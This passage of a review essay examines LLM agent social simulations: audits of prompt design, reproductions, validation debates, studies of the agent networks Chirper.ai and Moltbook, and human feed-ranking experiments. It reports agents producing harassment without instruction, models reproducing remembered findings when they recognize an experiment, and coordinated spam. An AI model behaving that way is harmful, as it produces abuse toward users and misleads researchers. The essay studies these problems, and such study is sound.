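| Interaction | Agents respond to what other agents do | The prompt tells a single agent that ten others chose A | 92.6% | 100% |
| Memory | Agents carry something over from earlier rounds | Each agent acts only once | 83.5% | 95.2% |
| Minimal control | The prompt doesn't ask for the behaviour under study | A study of belief tells agents to show confirmation bias | 46.7% | 46.4% |
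| Unawareness | The model can't tell from the prompt what the experiment is about | The prompt sets out a famous game, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma | 37.7% | 46.4% |
| Realism | Researchers compare the results with data on people | Researchers compare the results only with a mathematical model | 36.1% | 58.1% |

The percentages exclude studies that didn't report the relevant details. Studies that don't publish their prompts may well have more flaws, so the audit treats these pass rates as upper limits.

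To test unawareness, the researchers showed each study's prompt to six recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3, and asked what the experiment was about. The models answered correctly in 65.2 percent of all cases and in about 63 percent of cases from polarization studies. A study failed the test if at least three of the six models recognized it.

Participants who guess an experiment's purpose may act out the expected result. The psychologist Martin Orne reported in 1959 that one effect appeared only among people who could state the experimenter's hypothesis. Language models have an additional problem because their training text probably includes papers about the experiment and its usual outcome. A model can therefore reproduce a published finding from memory, and the result will look as if it emerged from the agents' interactions.

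In a pilot review of 39 papers, older models such as GPT-4o recognized only 50.8 percent of the experiments. The audit concludes that more capable models are less suitable for this kind of research. That is plausible, but the two figures come from different sets of papers, which may explain some of the increase. Running the older models on all 576 studies would show whether it does.

For minimal control, the same six models checked prompts for instructions that would steer agents towards the result the researchers were looking for. The models flagged 50.6 percent of prompts overall and 53 percent in polarization studies. This criterion allows persona details, such as personality traits, and any factor that a study openly tests, so a study of how selfish people share money may tell its agents to be selfish.

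### What changed in five reproductions

The researchers also rebuilt five published simulations, comparing each original design with one that met their criteria. They name a model for four of the five, either GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B or GPT-4o-mini, all of which are now old.

One of these simulations, by Liu and colleagues (2024), models the spread of false news among 30 agents, who talk for 20 rounds after two of them receive a false story. With the original prompt, which included an instruction to show confirmation bias, 56 percent of agents believed the story at the end. Without that instruction, 33 percent did, a difference of 23 percentage points. The difference was still 16 points when the researchers reworded both prompts.

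Agents that received the instruction repeated it in their reasoning before endorsing the story. Agents without it often asked for independent verification. In nearly all of their runs with scientific falsehoods, such as a story about hurricanes at the equator, every agent had rejected the story within five rounds. This resembles the drift towards the truth Chuang and colleagues found in their agents. The lower figure isn't necessarily more realistic, since many people who read such a story don't know where hurricanes form.

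A simulation by Cisneros-Velarde (2024) tested social balance theory, which predicts that friends will come to share friends and enemies. Agents were in groups of three, and each agent liked or disliked each of the others. A group was balanced if all three were friends, all three were enemies, or two friends shared an enemy. When the prompt listed every relationship, 61 percent of groups ended up balanced, compared with 34 percent when agents had to work out the others' relationships from conversation.

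The audit attributes much of this drop to unawareness, and some agents in the original version mentioned the theory in their reasoning. But the new version also gave agents less information. An agent that misjudges whether the other two are friends may leave the group unbalanced even when trying to follow the theory. A better test would list the relationships in both versions and change only how recognizable the experiment is.

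The audit's further claim that balance "vanishes" in the new version is too strong. Likes and dislikes among three agents can form 64 patterns. If both members of a pair must feel the same way about each other, only five of these are balanced, so random opinions would produce balance about 8 percent of the time.

In a telephone game, 15 agents pass a message along a chain. The original prompt asked them to pass it on "as accurately as possible", and the message lost its meaning faster when the researchers removed that phrase. They found no statistically significant difference between the prompt without the phrase and one that asked for inaccuracy, but the p-value of 0.079 is weak grounds for treating the two as equivalent.

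The herding experiment tested whether an agent would abandon its answer to a multiple-choice question when others disagreed. The original prompt gave the number of others who had chosen each option. In the new version, the agent talked with other agents that favoured a particular answer. The odds that an agent changed its answer were about 1.5 times as high in the original version as in the conversational one. For example, if 30 percent of agents changed their answers in the original, about 22 percent would do so in conversation.

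The last reproduction examined how a network grows, and the main result held. In the original simulation by De Marzo and colleagues (2023), each new agent saw how many friends the others had and chose whom to connect with. In the new version, each new agent talked to every existing agent and chose based on its impressions. In both networks, a few agents had many connections and many agents had few. Agents with ten times as many connections were roughly 80 times rarer in the original and 135 times rarer in the new version, a difference well within the statistical uncertainty. This suggests that attention can become very unequal even when agents can't see popularity counts, at least among 300 agents.

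### Weaknesses of the audit

The estimate of how many prompts steer their agents depends heavily on which model is the judge. GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 72 percent of prompts, while Gemini 3.7 Flash flagged only 27 percent. The researchers also compared the models' labels with human labels for 33 simulations, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. The average kappa was 0.49. At that level, two judges that each flag half of all prompts would agree about 75 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The models often wrongly flagged personality traits as steering, which would make the estimate too high.

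The five reproductions can't be used to estimate what share of the literature's results would change under a better design, because the researchers chose papers that had released complete code, made claims about human behaviour, and violated either minimal control or unawareness. The last criterion made a changed result more likely. The reproductions also mostly compared one simulation with another, so a changed result is good evidence that the design matters but doesn't show which version is closer to human behaviour. None of the five tested a ranking policy.

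A model may also recognize an experiment without behaving differently because of it. The audit's test prompt tells the model to forget its earlier instructions and name the phenomenon under study. An agent deciding whether to repost a joke gets no such request and may never consider what is being studied. Some studies would also be hard to disguise. If a prompt shows a Democrat several Republican posts and then asks how warmly they feel towards Republicans, almost any reader could guess that the study is about polarization.

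Two of the criteria fit simulated feeds poorly. The audit counts telling an agent how many others chose an option as a flaw, because people rarely learn about others' opinions that way. But on social media they do, because platforms display likes and follower counts. Replacing those numbers with conversations would make a simulated feed less realistic.

The other, more serious problem is that the audit accepts persona details. A simulation can therefore meet all six criteria even if a few partisan sentences in its personas produce most of its segregation, as Michailidis and colleagues found on Larooij and Törnberg's platform. A simulation that passes the audit still needs robustness tests such as those in TRAILS. Passing also doesn't guarantee that the published numbers will reproduce, a problem Sarangi and colleagues encountered with an echo-chamber study.

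### What researchers count as validation

*Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025), an earlier and smaller review, looked more closely at how researchers justify their simulations. It examined 35 papers, most of them found through a database search in March 2025. Fifteen relied entirely on subjective judgments, such as whether the agents seemed believable. Sometimes a language model made these judgments, which is a poor check because models tend to rate their own output more highly. About half of the papers included some objective comparison with outside evidence.

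Larooij and Törnberg judge simulations by operational validity, meaning that a model's output is accurate enough for its builders' purpose. If researchers want to know how a ranking policy affects who follows whom, showing that their agents' posts read like real tweets is weak evidence of validity, because the policy might never use a post's style. Better evidence would be that the agents share posts, respond to what they see and form ties as people do.

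By this standard, even the objective comparisons are often weak. The review counts Ferraro and colleagues' keyword comparison as objective, despite the weaknesses described earlier. A single person classified all 35 papers, and someone else might have classified some borderline cases differently. The main conclusion doesn't depend on a few cases, though, and the audit's low pass rate for realism also supports it.

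The preprint of the review, *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, also criticized most studies for relying on a single run and all of them for omitting the necessary sensitivity analysis. Practice has since improved, at least in the best work, and several of the studies described earlier ran each condition five to 30 times.

With a small model, cost is a weak reason to run a simulation only once. Larooij and Törnberg's review gives the example of 100 agents that make 100,000 requests in total, each with 100 input and 100 output tokens (words or word fragments). At the lowest OpenAI prices of June 2025, that comes to $5. A persona and a feed of ten posts might need 1,000 input tokens per request, raising the cost to $14 per run, or $140 for ten runs.

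More recent work has tried to test whether simulations reproduce the effects of interventions, which matters most for studying feeds. *Bias Cascade* (2026) asks a model which way an intervention will change people's behaviour, then checks whether agents running on that model reproduce the effect when they interact. For instance, a model might correctly predict that a warning label reduces sharing, while agents running on it share labelled posts just as often. The paper also cites evidence that choosing models or prompts for their accuracy on individual answers hasn't consistently improved estimates of treatment effects. The tests of individual agents described earlier are therefore useful for finding errors, but a good score on them isn't enough to trust a simulated comparison of two feeds.

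*LLM Social-Simulation Agents in the Wild* (2026) notes that GPT-4's simulated effects correlate strongly with those measured in people across hundreds of comparisons between experimental conditions, including some that postdate its training data. It argues that this is evidence that GPT-4 can predict such effects, but that replacing human participants also requires a reason to think the simulation captures the process that produces people's behaviour.

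For example, if a model's training data includes the finding that people spend less time on a chronological feed, a simulation using that model may correctly predict that a similar feed on a new platform will reduce use. That could help a platform decide what to test. But if the agents use the feed less because of that finding in the training data, the simulation provides no independent evidence about why people use it less.

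*Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks* (2026) tests several ways of imitating social media users in English and German. It recommends measuring a simulation's realism in the setting for which its components were fitted. An agent that imitates German users well might therefore need a new test before anyone uses it to imitate Americans.

Shared tests would make all this easier. In *Time to Close the Validation Gap in LLM Social Simulations*, Puelma Touzel, Sarangi and colleagues (2026) argue that the field should pause its expansion and consolidate around common benchmarks, open data and reproducible evaluation. They worry that policymakers and others will rely on simulators before anyone has validated them. The field is growing quickly. Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues searched Google Scholar for "LLM social simulation" on 31 March 2026 and got 4,200 results for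 2026 alone, though many were probably only loosely related.

I agree that shared benchmarks would help, especially for comparing feeds, because each team now chooses its own outcomes and can choose ones on which its agents do well. But if developers adjust their agents until they reproduce a fixed set of 20 well-known experiments, the benchmark will need new experiments to show whether the agents have improved more generally.

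### Whether language agents are too complicated

A deeper objection is that language models spoil what made simple simulations useful. Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell (2025), in *Too Human to Model*, illustrate it by imagining a language-model version of the Bass model, which describes how a new product spreads. In the ordinary version, each person who hasn't yet adopted the product has this chance of doing so in a given year:

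chance of adopting = 1 − (1 − p) × (1 − q × share of contacts who have adopted)

Here p is the influence of advertising and q is the influence of other people. If p is 0.01, q is 0.15 and 40 percent of someone's contacts use the product, the chance that the person adopts it is 6.9 percent. Doubling q raises the chance to 12.9 percent. The rule contains nothing else, so it is easy to see why adoption speeds up.

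Now replace the rule with agents who talk about the product. Zeng and colleagues identify five problems:

- A conversation lasts minutes, but each step of the model represents a year.
- Agents may chat about the weather, so the researcher has to keep them on the subject and cut them off, which makes the conversation less natural.
- Telling agents to adopt once enough friends have done so would make their decisions clear, but would also make the conversations pointless.
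- A cautious agent should stay in character, yet people's attitudes change over the years.
- The researcher ends up with a great deal of text that makes it harder to see why adoption rose.

They conclude that language agents can be too detailed to explain a social process and too artificial to represent it realistically. They would use such agents where wording matters, conversations happen in natural time, roles stay stable, and the aim isn't to explain a system-wide pattern.

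Simulated feeds meet most of these conditions. People read and repost within seconds, the wording of a post matters, and a run of ten or twenty turns is short enough for a persona to stay stable. But studies of ranking usually aim to explain system-wide patterns, such as segregation or unequal attention, which Zeng and colleagues think language agents are least suited to explain.

Larooij and Törnberg argue in their preprint that researchers can trust a model if it matches detailed evidence about the world, or if it is so simple that its mechanism is obvious, as in Schelling's model of neighbourhoods. In their view, simulations with language agents have so far met neither condition. They do think these simulations are promising for studying how people respond to stories and to the names they give their own groups, since rule-based agents can't understand either.

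The objection is a good reason to use a rule-based model when the content of posts doesn't matter. It is less convincing as an argument against language agents in general, because researchers can learn what drives a complicated simulation by removing parts of it. Michailidis and colleagues did this with their personas, without having to interpret every post.

Researchers can also combine the two kinds of model, as Hitz and colleagues did in their study of how behaviour spreads. To study feeds, they could measure how often language agents repost opponents under different conditions and use those rates in a rule-based network. The network would take less computation to run thousands of times and would be easier to correct with rates measured in people.

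### The case for exploratory use

In *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic. They identify five challenges: too little diversity among simulated people, bias for or against particular groups, a tendency to please the user, human-like answers produced by processes very unlike human ones, and poor performance in unfamiliar situations. They consider all five tractable and suggest giving models richer information about each person and training them on social science data. They think simulations are already good enough for pilot and exploratory studies, and that wider use may soon follow as models improve.

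Their argument mostly concerns simulations of research participants, such as survey respondents, and they base it on comparisons between language models and human participants. In a simulated platform, the simulated people must behave realistically and their interactions must also produce realistic results, so success with surveys would solve only part of the problem.

The tests described earlier give mixed support to the proposed remedies. Richer information about each person clearly helped in Park and colleagues' survey tests but barely helped in Peng and colleagues' study. Training on real users' behaviour improved PolicySim's agents only modestly, and more capable models haven't reliably reduced the exaggeration of group differences. These findings make a quick solution less likely, though they don't show that the challenges are intractable.

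Exploratory use is easier to justify because it doesn't require accurate estimates. Suppose a platform has eight ideas for a new feed but can test only two on its users. A simulation that picks the most promising ideas somewhat better than guessing would be worth running, even if it greatly exaggerates their effects. The main risk is that it rejects a good idea because the agents are less willing than people to engage with opponents. The platform could reduce that risk by running several models and persona formats and keeping any idea that does well in at least one of them.

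## Observations of social networks populated by AI agents

A few public websites give accounts to language-model agents, so researchers can watch large numbers of them interact without building a platform. Most of the research concerns Chirper.ai, which opened in April 2023 and resembles X, and Moltbook, which opened in January 2026 and resembles Reddit, with topic-based communities, comments and votes.

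Both sites are much larger than most simulations and run for longer. Tens of thousands of Chirper agents posted over a year. The sites also have working feeds that the researchers didn't design, so they couldn't have chosen the settings to get an interesting result. But researchers can't change the ranking policy and rerun the site with the same agents, as they can in controlled ranking experiments. They seldom know an agent's full persona or which model it uses, and on Moltbook they can't always tell whether an agent or a person wrote a post.

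Reports about social networks populated by AI agents often merge the question of how agents behave among themselves with the question of whether they behave as people would. The first matters to anyone running a platform that agents use, and the second to anyone who wants to use agents as stand-ins for people. A finding that agents rarely answer one another helps with the first question whether or not people do the same.

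### Chirper.ai compared with Mastodon

A person creates a Chirper agent by writing a short description of a character. The platform uses a language model to expand the description into a backstory and biography, then repeatedly prompts the agent to choose an action, such as posting, replying or following. Each agent has a memory of its past posts and actions. *Are you in a Masquerade?* (2023) names ChatGPT as the site's model, while *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (2026), which covers the year to April 2024, describes a pool of several models. A change in the agents' behaviour could therefore come from a change of model.

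*Characterizing LLM-driven Social Network* (Zhu, He and colleagues, 2025) compares 65,856 Chirper agents with users of the largest server on Mastodon, a network used mainly by people. The 7.7 million Chirper "posts" in the paper's summary include comments, with about 1.5 million posts and 6.3 million comments. The Mastodon data contain 16 million posts from 2024. The paper gives two figures for the number of Mastodon users, over 117,000 in the summary and 177,355 in the description of the data.

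| Measure | Chirper.ai | Mastodon |
|---|---|---|
| Posts and comments with emojis | 23.2% | 3.3% |
| Posts and comments that mention another account | 31.3% | 3.3% |
| Average share of an account's posts that disclose personal information | 42% | 23% (people only) |
| Posts and comments that contain harassment | 1.5% | 0.4% (declared bots only) |
| Clustering coefficient | 0.095 | 0.149 |
| Accounts in the largest group where follow links lead from anyone to anyone else | 76% | 26% |

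Of the agents' 232,858 mentions of accounts outside the dataset, 99.83 percent named agents that didn't exist. In their summary, Zhu and colleagues apply this percentage to all mentions, which is too broad because the figure excludes mentions of agents in the dataset.

Agents often imitated abuse. On average, 16.7 percent of the comments on an abusive post were abusive, compared with 2.0 percent on other posts. Agents also became abusive without being told to, since at least a fifth of the abusive posts in each main category came from agents with inoffensive descriptions. Abusive posts attracted only 0.7 percent more comments than others, a difference that is statistically significant because the dataset is so large but has little practical importance. Some of it may reflect human choices, because creators can direct their agents to comment on particular posts.

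The difference in connectivity may come partly from how the researchers collected the accounts. They found many of the Chirper agents by following links from one account to the next, which favours well-connected accounts, but took the Mastodon users from one server's public timeline.

### Homophily, influence and ideology over a year

In *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, Hashemi and Macy (2026) followed about 32,000 English-language Chirper agents from April 2023 to May 2024. Agents were 1.91 times as likely to follow an agent with similar posts as a random one. Hashemi and Macy measured similarity when the tie formed, so later influence can't explain the difference.

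Hashemi and Macy also found signs of influence. Agents' posts became less like their backstories over time, and the similarity between connected agents rose about sixfold over a year. Similarity also rose among 4,805 agents that had no backstory. But a new model or a site-wide fashion could also make connected agents more alike, and Hashemi and Macy call their study descriptive, not causal. Comparing connected agents with unconnected agents over the same months would help separate these explanations. In the persona experiments described earlier, a few sentences had a strong effect over ten turns. If that effect fades, it would matter for longer simulations.

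About 31 percent of the agents published at least one toxic post, a threshold that is easy to meet when agents average more than 200 posts each. Toxic agents tended to follow one another, but only about half as strongly as in two human networks (an assortativity of 0.064, compared with 0.125 and 0.150).

The political results are harder to interpret. Among agents that often posted about politics and had a clear leaning, 1,678 were liberal and 310 conservative. Ties between the two groups were 0.34 times as common as chance would predict, compared with 0.53 in a human network. With these group sizes, 26 percent of random ties would cross political lines, so the ratio implies that about 9 percent did. The generated friendship networks that overestimated political homophily had the same 0.34 ratio.

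Hashemi and Macy nevertheless conclude that Chirper agents "cluster less by group" than people, partly because ties within a group were only 1.23 times as common as chance, compared with 1.40 for people. This comparison is misleading because random ties among so many liberals would stay within a group 74 percent of the time. Even if every tie stayed within a group, the ratio would be only 1 / 0.74, or about 1.36. Political assortativity is better evidence for their conclusion, at 0.13 among agents and 0.58 among people. Since assortativity accounts for how many ties each group has, the two figures for agents would be consistent if conservative agents had few ties overall.

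### Ranking and attention on Moltbook

Moltbook's agents run on OpenClaw, a program that an owner installs and connects to a language model. Private text files set out the agent's personality and instructions. At regular intervals, in a step called the heartbeat, the agent downloads a checklist from Moltbook and follows it, reading the feed and then perhaps commenting or posting.

For *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from Moltbook's first 40 days. Moltbook ranks posts by a score that depends on votes, but agents seldom vote. About 54 percent of posts and 97 percent of comments received no upvotes, and posts received about 6 downvotes for every 1,000 upvotes. Votes therefore provide little information for ranking most posts. Ranking by comments could produce a completely different feed. For example,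 one post had 99,463 recorded comments and two upvotes.

The upvotes agents gave were distributed very unequally. The Gini coefficient across posts was about 0.78, compared with about 0.35 if the same number of upvotes were distributed at random. Across agents, it was between 0.90 and 0.93, depending on which of the study's figures one uses.

The feed may have caused some of this inequality by ranking posts with early upvotes higher. Zerhoudi and colleagues favour this explanation because posts with more comments also had more upvotes (a correlation of 0.32), while a post's length hardly mattered (0.06). But a good post could attract both comments and votes without any help from the feed. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know which posts each agent saw, and Moltbook's public data don't include this. Ranking can't explain all of the inequality, though. The account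 with the most karma, Moltbook's reputation score, had 235,000 points and only four posts, although no post on the site had more than 7,858 upvotes.

Moltbook's checklist and instructions may have influenced agents more than the feed did. About 63 percent of posts went to m/general, the only community named in the platform's posting examples. Cryptocurrency spam made up nearly two thirds of its posts. Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies of the instructions to compare behaviour before and after six changes. Around 1 March, Moltbook redesigned the checklist to tell agents not to post "just because it's been a while" and to upvote whatever they enjoyed. Daily posts fell by 48 percent, but the share of comments with upvotes rose only from 4.4 to 4.8 percent.

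There was no control group, and the redesign changed several instructions at once, so the drop in posts can't be attributed to any one sentence. Still, the size of the drop suggests that when researchers find that a new feed changes how much their simulated agents post, they should check whether a small edit to the agents' instructions changes it more.

### Shallow conversations

In 85.6 percent of the Moltbook threads with comments, no comment received a reply, and 91.4 percent of authors never commented in their own threads. The first figure may be somewhat too high because Moltbook's programming interface doesn't return every nested comment. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) found that only 13.2 percent of threads with at least 25 comments had no replies to comments, but the longest chain of replies in threads of this length was typically just three comments.

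People's conversations usually have deeper reply threads than agents' do. *Do Agents Repair When Challenged -- or Just Reply?* (2026) matched five Moltbook communities with Reddit communities on similar subjects, such as philosophy. On average, 66.3 percent of Reddit comments replied to another comment, compared with 6.4 percent on Moltbook, and the gap was large in every pair.

When one agent had commented on another's post, the other had also commented on one of the first agent's posts in only 3.3 percent of cases. Zerhoudi and colleagues contrast this with 22 percent on Twitter, but the Twitter figure counts users who follow each other, which takes less effort than writing a comment. On Chirper, 42.8 percent of follows were mutual. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) makes a fairer comparison, between comment networks on Moltbook and Reddit, and also found much more reciprocity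 on Reddit.

### How much people steered the accounts

People influence Moltbook, although it is presented as a site for agents. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that owners can use the private files to set an agent's beliefs, topics and posting rules. Owners can also tell an agent to post something immediately. Early on, a security flaw let people post directly as any agent.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to estimate this influence from the timing of posts. An agent that follows its heartbeat should post at fairly regular intervals, whereas a person may intervene at any time. The measure is the coefficient of variation:

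coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

Li classified accounts with values below 0.5 as autonomous and those with values above 1 as human-influenced. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3 percent were autonomous by this measure and 54.8 percent were human-influenced. The rest were unclear.

These percentages are not reliable estimates of human control. Moltbook changed the recommended heartbeat from every four hours to every 30 minutes on 5 February, during the two weeks covered by the data. An agent that posted exactly every four hours for five days and then exactly every half hour for another five would have a coefficient of about 1.24, so the method would count it as human-influenced although nobody had intervened. Zerhoudi and colleagues found irregular timing in 99 of the 100 most active long-lasting accounts, which often acted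 several times a minute, but took it as a sign of automated scripts rather than human influence.

Li's main check used a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents. Irregular accounts made up 87.7 percent of those that posted in the first six hours, as expected if their owners were paying attention. But Li also attributes a later rise in regular accounts to agents that "required no manual reconfiguration", which contradicts the premise that owners had to reconnect them.

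The shutdown study became well known for tracing six viral themes, including talk of AI consciousness and a lobster-themed religion called Crustafarianism. None of the themes began with a clearly regular account, but this is weak evidence that people were responsible for them. Only 15.3 percent of the classified accounts were regular, so six accounts picked at random would include no regular ones 37 percent of the time (0.847⁶).

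The evidence of coordinated spam is stronger. Four accounts wrote 32 percent of the comments in Li's data, almost all of them on 5 February. When several of these accounts commented on the same post, the typical gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Any average that includes that day partly reflects this one burst of spam, whether a person or a program started it.

Counting owners doesn't settle the matter either. The security company Wiz found about 17,000 human accounts behind a claimed 1.5 million agents. Zerhoudi and colleagues later found 106,916 X accounts linked to agents, nearly all of them to only one agent, and concluded that there were no bot farms. But one person can open many X accounts, and 71 percent of the linked accounts had a default picture and no biography.

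### Agents as users and agents as stand-ins

Moltbook can be useful for studying agents in their own right, as a recommender study shows. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (Li, Han and Zhang, 2026) tested nine ways of predicting which new communities an agent would join in the tenth week of data. Ten recommendations based only on popularity included, on average, 2.3 percent of the new communities an agent joined. Ten from matrix factorization, the personalized method that RecAgent uses, included 1.5 percent. Matrix factorization also did worse than popularity among the most active agents, so a lack of data doesn't fully explain the result.

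This makes popularity a sensible starting point for recommending communities to agents, but it doesn't prove that agents lack preferences. The test excluded communities an agent had already joined, which removed the clearest evidence of lasting interest. Popular communities may also be the ones agents see most often. Agents' public descriptions barely improved the predictions, but the descriptions were typically only 33 characters long, and over a third of active agents had none. These descriptions correspond to the public biography in a simulation, while the persona is in the owner's private files, which the researchers couldn't see.

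Using agents as stand-ins for people requires evidence that they would respond to a new feed as people would. *Artificial intelligence chatbots mimic human collective behaviour* (2024) found that Chirper agents formed communities around shared languages and similar posts, and argued that artificial societies may therefore help researchers simulate human groups. (Its first author works for Artificial Societies, a company with an interest in the idea.) This homophily does resemble human behaviour, but agents could group by language simply because they search for and answer posts in the language of their own prompts. The resemblance doesn't show how they would respond to a new feed.

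Moltbook's flat conversations are equally weak evidence against simulations with human personas. About 62 percent of its agents describe themselves in terms of AI or technology, and the site doesn't instruct them to imitate particular people. Chirper's characters are closer to personas, but cats were among the five most common themes in their backstories. Neither population resembles a sample of voters, so differences between the agents' behavior and people's could come from the characters, the software or the language model.

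Researchers also disagree about whether Moltbook's agents influence one another. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that agents responded strongly to social rewards and adopted the norms of their communities. Another study, described in The Decoder's *Moltbook's alleged AI civilization is just a massive void*, found no socialization, defined as change caused by sustained interaction beyond what the model would do on its own. These results may be compatible, since an agent could copy the style of a popular post in its prompt without any lasting change.

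Moltbook's operators could answer many of these questions by randomly assigning agents to different ranking policies and recording what each agent sees. That would provide much better evidence about how feeds affect agents, but researchers would still have to test the same policies on people to learn whether they respond the same way.

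## Field experiments on real feeds and how they compare

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, an experiment led by Jonathan Stray, tested five new rankings in the feeds of real people on Facebook, X and Reddit during the 2024 US presidential election campaign. On average, the rankings narrowed people's thermometer gap by about 1.5 degrees. The experiment is the closest human counterpart to the simulated bridging feeds, but it measured how people felt about the two parties, whereas the simulations measured who followed or replied to whom.

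### Five rankings on three platforms

Participants installed a browser extension that let the researchers change their feeds without the platforms' cooperation. When a participant opened a feed, the extension sent the first posts (50 on X and Reddit) to the researchers' server, which could reorder, remove or add posts before the feed appeared. The control group's posts also went through the server but came back unchanged, so a slower feed couldn't explain a difference between the groups.

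The team screened more than 250,000 people and spent over $400,000 to recruit 9,386 who completed a survey and kept the extension for at least a week. About 1,400 people received each ranking, and about 2,700 were in the control group. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025, though three of the rankings started only in October.

| Ranking | What it does to the feed | Change in polarization index |
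|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moves up posts and comments that a classifier scores highly for qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | −0.015 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Does the same, and moves down insults, threats and moral outrage | −0.042* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaces the most political fifth of the feed with posts that defy stereotypes, such as a prominent conservative supporting a Democrat | −0.020 |
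| Diverse Approval | Replaces political posts with ones that GPT-4o-mini expects both parties to value | −0.011 |
| Add News | Adds posts from 95 reliable news outlets, up to 15 percent of the feed | −0.044* |

The index combines the thermometer gap with a similar gap in how comfortable people are having friends from each party. The table gives changes relative to the control group, measured in standard deviations, and an asterisk marks statistical significance at the 5 percent level.

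Across all five rankings, the index fell by 0.027 standard deviations. This is significant (p ≈ 0.02), but the researchers preregistered ten primary outcomes, and a strict correction for ten tests would require a p-value below 0.005. All five estimates are in the same direction, but this is weaker evidence than it appears because they share one control group.

The thermometer gap fell by 1.5 degrees, a drop that is significant only at the 10 percent level. The gap averaged 40 degrees, so it shrank by about 4 percent. The long-term rise in the United States is about 0.6 degrees a year, so the researchers describe the drop as a reversal of two and a half years. That comparison is correct, but the change would be very hard to notice in any one person.

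The five estimates have standard errors of 0.017 to 0.019 and differ from one another about as much as they would by chance if every ranking had the same true effect. The asterisks therefore don't show that two of the rankings work and the other three don't.

The experiment found no significant effect on well-being, empathy for the other party, support for partisan violence or beliefs about the other side's support for it. Knowledge of the news did not measurably improve either, even with Add News. Trust in other people reportedly rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. The published scale runs from 0 for "most people can be trusted" to 100 for "you can't be too careful", so the increase means more trust only if the researchers reversed the scale before their analysis.

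People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly with Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, which both show people posts from accounts they don't follow. A platform that adopted Add News to reduce polarization might therefore annoy its users.

The researchers report that, averaged over all five new rankings, time spent rose by 0.32 minutes a day on X and fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit. These figures are almost identical to their separate results for the two Uprank Bridging rankings alone, as are their figures for likes, shares and other actions. A simple average of the five separate estimates gives a rise of 0.13 minutes on X and falls of 0.29 on Facebook and 0.12 on Reddit, so the reported averages probably cover only those two rankings. Diverse Approval reduced time on X by half a minute.

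Participants didn't see much of the new feeds. The extension worked only in desktop browsers, where people spent an average of about six minutes a day on Facebook, three on X and two on Reddit. The effects might be larger if the rankings also applied to phones.

### Demoting partisan hostility on X

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment with people who used X much more. The participants were 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who spent an average of 44 minutes a day on X in their browsers. A language model checked each political post in their feeds for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. A post with at least four counted as hostile.

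After some participants had used their normal feeds for three days, the extension pushed hostile posts far down their feeds for a week. In a parallel experiment, other participants saw extra hostile posts that matched their own politics. Each experiment had its own control group.

| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure compared with control | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, after the experiment | +2.11 degrees | −2.48 degrees |
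| Warmth towards the other party, while using the feed | +3.24 degrees | −2.56 degrees |
| Anger while using the feed (0–100) | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness while using the feed (0–100) | −3.68 | +4.38 |

The opposite results in the two experiments are good evidence that hostile posts affect how people feel about the other party. The sizes of the effects are less certain, since the 95 percent confidence interval for the increase of 2.11 degrees runs from 0.15 to 4.06. The changes in anger and sadness had disappeared by the final survey. That survey took place the day after the experiment, so nobody knows how long the change in warmth lasted.

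The 1.5 degrees in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* is a change in the gap between the ratings of the two parties, while the earlier experiment's 2.1 degrees is a change in the rating of the other party alone. The paper compares the two figures as if both were changes in polarization, but they are equivalent only if participants in the earlier experiment kept the same feelings about their own party.

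Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in reposts, likes or time spent. They also found that political posts attracted more engagement than other posts, but that hostile political posts attracted no more engagement than moderate ones. In Törnberg and colleagues' 2023 simulation, by contrast, agents' replies to upsetting posts kept pushing those posts up the engagement-ranked feed. The GPT-3.5 agents may have been too easy to provoke, especially since they were instructed to comment on whatever was likely to affect them emotionally.

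### Chronological feeds and like-minded sources

Three experiments that academics ran with Meta around the 2020 election found no effect on polarization. One of them, by Andrew Guess and colleagues, gave Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed. The feed changed the political content they saw and lowered their engagement, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes.

Another experiment removed most reshared posts from people's feeds and detected no effect on their attitudes. It partly runs, on real people, a test missing from Larooij and Törnberg's work, which is to switch off reposting on their simulated platform. The result doesn't rule out their explanation, which concerns who follows whom, but it doesn't support the idea that reposting makes people dislike the other party.

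The remaining experiment, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), reduced posts from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's politics. It included 23,377 Facebook users and lasted three months. Posts from these like-minded sources averaged 36 percent of the total in the treatment group and 54 percent in the control group. The reduction had no measurable effect on eight sets of attitudes, including affective polarization.

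The 2020 experiments could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. If ratings varied as much as in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, where the standard deviation of the thermometer gap was 35 degrees, that limit is about 4 degrees. The experiments could easily have missed an effect of 1.5 or 2.1 degrees. Their null results therefore don't contradict the small effects found in 2024, although they do make large effects unlikely.

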